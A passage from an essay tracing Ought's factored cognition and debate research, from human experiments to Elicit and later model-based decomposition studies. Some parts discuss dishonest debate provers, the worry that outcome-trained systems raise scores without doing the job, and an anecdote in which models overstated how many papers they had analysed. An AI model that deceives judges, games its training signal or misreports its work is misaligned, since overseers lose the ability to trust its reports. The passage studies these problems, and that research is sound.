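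In the logical example, the estimator can give both assertions a probability of 50%. To gain, a dishonest prover must say which figure is too high. They don't know, so their guesses are no better than a coin flip and on average they gain about nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the estimator needs computing effort comparable to the prover's. Irving added in the comments that the two must also have similar knowledge and abilities, since a much stronger prover could still hide things. Ought's experts had read the same text, so they shared at least some of the relevant knowledge.

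The protocol makes it harder for honest provers to win, because an estimator can defeat a sound argument by doubting many of its steps a little. The proof that honest provers win therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. The majority of three independent pieces of evidence, each 90% reliable, is right about 97% of the time, but an argument that needs all three to be right holds only about 73% of the time. Ought's claim trees were like the second argument, since they failed if any step failed. In the film review of Ruth's bad day, an expert could have offered several incidents as separate signs that the critic liked the film, and let the judges accept the claim if most of those signs held up.

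The result is purely theoretical, and the first version of its main theorem contained an error. According to the July 2026 version, three researchers who joined as authors found the error and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. She said the protocol does not solve her original examples. She had always seen the difficulty as recognising good arguments, since a judge can stay safe by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her own experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent evidence.

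Human experiments could help settle how common obfuscation is in practice. Irving thought that later studies had been too weak to detect it. Barnes wanted well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each question, and she wanted experiments to aim for very high reliability rather than a statistically significant gain over a baseline. If honest debaters usually found stable arguments under those conditions, she would have reason to think that obfuscation is rare in practice. If skilled debaters kept failing to find them for answers they knew to be right, the new protocol would be safe but would reject much of what the experts know.

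## From human workers to language models

Ought had always planned to hand its participants' work over to machines. In 2019, while participants were still playing the game with the honest and the malicious expert, William Saunders led small projects meant to show how soon that might be possible.

### Splitting questions with GPT-2

One project used Complex Web Questions, a public set of questions that take more than one lookup to answer, such as what role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. Ought built a system around GPT-2 that wrote the subquestions, sent each one to Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

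Ought did not report how often a single search for the whole question would have found the answer, so the 30% figure doesn't show how much splitting the questions helped. The questions were also easy to split because their wording indicated the steps, so GPT-2 mostly had to rearrange a sentence.

Numerical estimation requires more creativity. To estimate the number of cells in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog, someone must think to divide the volume of the frog by the volume of one of its cells. Ought collected human examples of such steps and trained GPT-2 to produce them. GPT-2 learned only when the examples followed a strict format: the question, a formal restatement, two quantities to look up, and a rule for combining them. Even then, its steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time.

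Requiring a match is a strict test, since a model that divided the frog's mass by the mass of a cell would have failed even though that approach could work. Ought called the results of both projects weak initial evidence that training language models on decomposition might be promising.

Ought also wanted to estimate how much human data it would take to automate the participants' work. It started from a 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, which found that a model's error on new examples falls as a power of the amount of training data. If the error with *n* examples is

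L(n) = a · n⁻ᵇ

then halving it always takes the same multiple of the data, *k* = 2^(1/b). Ought found the same pattern on small decomposition tasks. A team can therefore measure *k* on a small sample and work out the price of a better model before paying for the data.

Suppose a team has 1,000 demonstrations and wants to cut the error to an eighth, which means halving it three times. If each halving takes *k* times as many demonstrations, the team needs 64,000 when *k* is 4 and a million when *k* is 10. These values of *k* are invented, since Ought's update gives none. At one minute per demonstration and the $25 an hour that Ought paid its contractors, the demonstrations would cost about $27,000 in the first case and $417,000 in the second. Ought compared *k* for different ways of writing down the estimation questions, which helped it settle on the strict format. However, the error in the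 formula measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a human demonstration, and a model can do this well without decomposing new questions well.

### The end of the experiments with people

Ought did not announce the end of its factored evaluation experiments at the time. The film review report of January 2020 still listed improvements for the next study, and in February Ought (2020) described its work as "mostly with human experts". Later that year, Ought mentioned in passing that it had finished them at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit, an app for making forecasts.

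The closest thing to an explanation from the time is Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), the November post that presented Elicit. It does not discuss the experiments, but it says that Ought wanted to make good reasoning abundant and considered human work "too expensive" for that. It also describes factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as unproven, though Ought expected that machines would probably need something like them to exceed human performance on questions without quick feedback. Ought planned to use forecasting to test these methods.

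Ought could afford to continue the experiments with human participants. It had just raised $3.8 million, including $900,000 from Christiano and $2,593,333 from Open Philanthropy. The second sum matches the total of two grants, $1,000,000 over two years in Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2019)* and $1,593,333 in Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*. At the October 2019 rate of 150 hours a week, participants cost about $195,000 a year, so the donations would have covered their pay for about 19 years, before staff salaries. But Ought could not have offered the public a service in which a single question takes hundreds of assignments.

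Ought gave a different reason in an August 2022 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, when someone asked why it was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. It said that in its early experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. It had tried SAT questions and film reviews, and when an experiment failed, it couldn't tell whether the mechanism was at fault or the task needed simplifying. The findings seemed "brittle" and unlikely to hold in real use. With a product, the users' needs determine the task.

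This recollection comes from people who by then had a product to explain, but it fits the ambiguous outcome of the film review study.

Byun gave a further reason in a 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. She said that she and Stuhlmüller were both product people at heart, and that research has an effect only if somebody else builds it into something. Stuhlmüller had wanted to make tools for reasoning since his student days and had founded a non-profit because the technology wasn't ready. The wish for a product therefore predated the experiments, so disappointment with them can't fully explain Elicit.

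OpenAI released GPT-3, its much larger successor to GPT-2, in mid-2020, about half a year after the last factored evaluation experiment. That was too late to explain why the experiments stopped, but it may well explain why Ought never went back to human workers. Ought doesn't say so directly in any of its accounts, although it does discuss using language models to suggest whole decompositions in the November post.

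Some years after Evans's post on the film review study, Wei Dai commented under it that the results did not seem conclusive and that the promised further experiments had never appeared. He asked what had happened and what it implied for factored cognition as an approach to alignment. The comment still had no reply in September 2025. Ought's 2022 answer partly explains what happened, but Ought has not answered the second question. It neither declared the approach a failure nor showed that it works.

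### From forecasts to research papers

Elicit began as a small tool for turning beliefs into probabilities. Ought described it in *Introducing Elicit*, an undated note to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The note seems to predate the November post, since the app it describes handled only one type of question. A user might enter a 50% chance that a product launches before June and a 90% chance that it launches before December. Elicit drew a probability curve consistent with both and listed other beliefs that the curve implied, which the user could accept or correct.

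At this stage people did all the decomposing. For example, one forecaster broke down the question of whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade* if President Trump nominated a new justice. Ought hoped Elicit would learn from such examples to suggest single factors at first, and eventually complete breakdowns for the user to review.

The app soon changed direction. Ought added features based on GPT-3, in which a user gave a few examples of a small task and Elicit repeated it over thousands of publications. Ought then turned to literature reviews because they have established methods for combining studies, because people must know what is already known before they can add to it, and because researchers wanted help with them most. By August 2022 Ought had ten staff, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and about 10,000 used it each month.

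Each language model call in Elicit did a job much like a Mosaic worker's. To check whether a trial used a placebo, for example, one call might receive a single paragraph and return a confidence level with the relevant phrases. The big difference was that Ought's staff wrote the subquestions, whereas Mosaic participants had to invent them in 90 seconds without having read the passage. The staff could spend weeks developing questions for clinical trials, reading as many papers as they liked, and then apply the same questions to every paper. In 2019 Ought had concluded that good strategies need sustained attention from a few people, and Elicit made that possible.

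Focusing on the reliability of trials made the problem much easier, but also different. Researchers have agreed for decades on what makes a trial reliable, so Ought was writing down an existing procedure, whereas Stuhlmüller had worried in 2018 about problems for which nobody has a procedure.

### Supervising process

In April 2022 Ought gave the idea a new name and made a broader argument for it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which contrasts two ways of building machine learning systems. A process-based system consists of steps that people can understand, and its developers supervise those steps directly. Developers of an outcome-based system train the whole system on its final results and let training determine how it works internally.

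*The spectrum*, the main section of Ought's 2022 essay, uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of a process-based system. Engineers expected the telescope to work before seeing it work, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. The game-playing program MuZero is an example of an outcome-based system. One part of it looks like a model of the world, but its developers trained all the parts together to win, so that part need not represent anything a person would recognise.

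Ought gave two reasons for preferring to train systems on process rather than results. The first was that some questions, such as what a policy will do over thirty years, have no results to train on, so a system trained only on results can't learn to answer them. The second was Christiano's worry that a system might learn to raise its score without doing the job.

According to the essay, the main obstacle to building a process-based system is that developers must reduce long tasks to short ones that each make sense independently. Ought put the words "factored cognition" in brackets after this requirement. The new programme therefore depended on a positive answer to the question behind the 2018 experiments. Ought softened the requirement by noting that most systems could mix the two kinds of training. For example, a question-answering system might use understandable steps and still learn from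 users' ratings which search queries work best.

Ought conceded that process-based systems might be outcompeted by systems trained end to end. End-to-end training can almost always improve any single measure, and in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already displaced more structured ones. Ought hoped that a process-based system could be protected by having one component propose changes and another reject any that would make the system harder to understand. But it admitted that this works only within a single system, and only if components that have a role of their own are fairly clearly distinct from those that don't.

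### Repairing a decomposition step by step

Later in 2022 Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a program developers can use to chain language model calls, and a tutorial for them, the Factored Cognition Primer. ICE records the input and output of each call. If a chain gives a wrong answer about a trial's placebo, for example, the developer can open the steps one by one to find the first bad one. Patchwork had kept the same kind of record of its users' actions, but ICE does not need a person to carry out any of the steps.

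*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought used the tool. The researchers ran a program on a set of papers and looked for the step that failed most often. They repaired that step by splitting it further, giving the model more context, or asking it to reason before answering, and then ran the program again. They compared the refined programs with simpler ones that did more of the work in a single step.

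| Task | Simpler program | Refined program |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a trial | 25% correct | 65% correct |
| Judge whether participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These gains are far larger than the four points that separated one and two layers of claims in the film review study, but they come from a different kind of test. The people who refined the programs could see the whole task, the correct answers and every mistake, while the 2018 workers saw almost none of this. Some of the repairs also added to the text given to a single step, whereas factored cognition is meant to keep that text short. The study is good evidence that a developer can improve a decomposition by inspecting it, but it provides little evidence about whether a group of isolated workers could have found one.

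In the 2022 session, Ought also acknowledged limits to what it could learn from its models. It described them as "barely capable enough" to replace crowd workers, and said the best solution to some of Elicit's problems might simply be a bigger model.

### Elicit becomes a company

On 25 September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Ought sold its intellectual property to the company, and most of its staff moved there. Owain Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision as an independent board with no stake in the new company, using an outside valuation to help set the price. Ought received shares in Elicit, which raised $9 million from investors. At the time, Elicit claimed that more than 200,000 researchers used it each month.

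The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years and said that Ought might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors. In January 2026, the spin-off announcement was still the newest item on Ought's *Updates* page. Foresight Institute's profile of Andreas Stuhlmüller describes Ought in the past tense, as a non-profit that explored factored cognition and process supervision. Stuhlmüller runs Elicit, which now focuses on the life sciences.

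In June 2026 Stuhlmüller and Byun described Elicit on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Radically Better Reasoning*. The company was working with seven of the twenty largest life sciences companies, on tasks that ranged from ranking possible drug targets to justifying a drug's price to regulators. Its staff had rebuilt the product around a small programming language for research procedures. A language model writes a short program in this language, for example to screen a set of papers and then extract data from those that pass. Elicit's software runs the program as written, so it treats every paper the same way, even in a set of ten thousand.

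Stuhlmüller said he still wanted such a guarantee because of a test he had run a few days earlier. He had told Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had really analysed. Some replies acknowledged that the work had not covered 100 papers. He blamed training on results, since a reader who saw only the finished report would not have noticed the shortfall. He called the test anecdotal and gave no counts, and he sells the alternative, so the test can't show how common the problem is.

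He was less sure of the general case than Ought had been in 2022. He called his team's early faith in checking the process "young and naive", though he thought the reasons for it had largely held up. The leading models had become far more capable mainly through training on results, as Ought had feared, and Elicit now builds on those models. He considered it an open question how much people should check the outputs and how much they should check the process.

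### Models as workers with little context

A language model fits Ought's original idea of a worker better than a person does. It keeps no information between calls except what is passed to it, so it can't remember earlier workspaces in the same tree, as Ought's participants could. It also answers in seconds, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But it has general knowledge from training, which may include the text the experimenter is trying to hide.

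EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried factored cognition early on with GPT-3. In its branched test, the model had to evaluate a function defined in terms of another function, which could depend on a third. Separate calls to the model worked out which values were needed and then combined them. Each call included the definitions and one piece of the problem. In the other condition, GPT-3 had to give the final value directly.

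| Levels of functions | Function evaluations needed | Accuracy with separate calls | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | up to 3 | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | up to 7 | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The second column is calculated from the design. Decomposition helped at every level, but accuracy still fell sharply with depth because GPT-3 got a single evaluation right only 22% of the time.

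The test may also understate what GPT-3 could do. One worked step in EleutherAI's published example prompt gives the value of f(5) as 5 but then calculates with the correct value, 44. A model might learn from this example to ignore the answers passed up to it. Today's models are much better at arithmetic, so the absolute figures hardly matter now, but errors still multiply in the same way.

EleutherAI also tested GPT-3 on word problems with five possible answers each. With worked solutions as examples, GPT-3 got between 21% and 22% right, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI attributed the poor result to noisy data and to the conceptual leap from the story to the calculation, which the example solutions left out. Ought's workers also found deciding what to calculate the hardest part of the work.

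*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of errors that multiply over many steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of a language model, which saw the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and for each move they sampled answers until one led every other by a fixed number of votes. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

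Simple probability explains why voting works so well here. If a worker is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, then the right answer is the first to lead by *m* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵐ)

The table applies this to a worker who is right 99% of the time, the rate used in earlier estimates for Ought's trees.

| Lead required | Average votes per move | Chance of a million moves without an error |
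|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | effectively zero |
| 2 | about 2 | effectively zero |
| 3 | about 3 | 34% |
| 4 | about 4 | 99% |

Taking four votes per move makes success nearly certain on a task that would otherwise be hopeless. Ought had the same idea when it began ensembling in 2019, but it would have had to pay and wait for four people at every step. With models, the number of steps and the occasional careless mistake are no longer serious obstacles, at least for tasks of this type.

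Like Ought's majority votes, the rule works only when workers are usually right. If 60% of judges get a step wrong, requiring a lead of four votes would give the wrong answer about 84% of the time. Copies of a single model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so extra votes may add less information than they would with different people.

The puzzle also has a known procedure, which Meyerson and colleagues wrote into every prompt. Their system shows that models can carry out a decomposition of almost any length once someone has supplied it. Elkins's lambda calculus test in Affable was similar in this respect, though Meyerson and colleagues had to deal with workers who make random mistakes.

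*Recursive Language Models*, by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), comes closer to the problem of finding the decomposition. A model receives a question about a text too long for it to read, and the text is stored as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect, search or split the text, and can send any piece with a question to another call of a model. It then combines the replies. The researchers report that this works on inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model's limit, and gives better answers than ordinary prompting on some shorter ones.

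The stored text works like a pointer in Mosaic, and the top model is like the first worker on an SAT question, who sees the question and an unopened passage. This time nobody writes the subquestions in advance. But the main experiments used only one level of delegation. The top model can also read as much of the text as fits in its context and keep its notes between steps, so it plans with far more context than Ought's 400 or 650 characters. The benchmarks also have answers that a program can check, such as a fact in a thousand documents or a count of matching entries.

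Ought's film review study had an expert who picked true quotations to support a false claim, but neither the puzzle nor the long documents involve such an expert. Stuhlmüller said in 2024 that if the models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run the same experiments "just with models". Ought's list of posts doesn't include a repeat of the film review study with models as judges.
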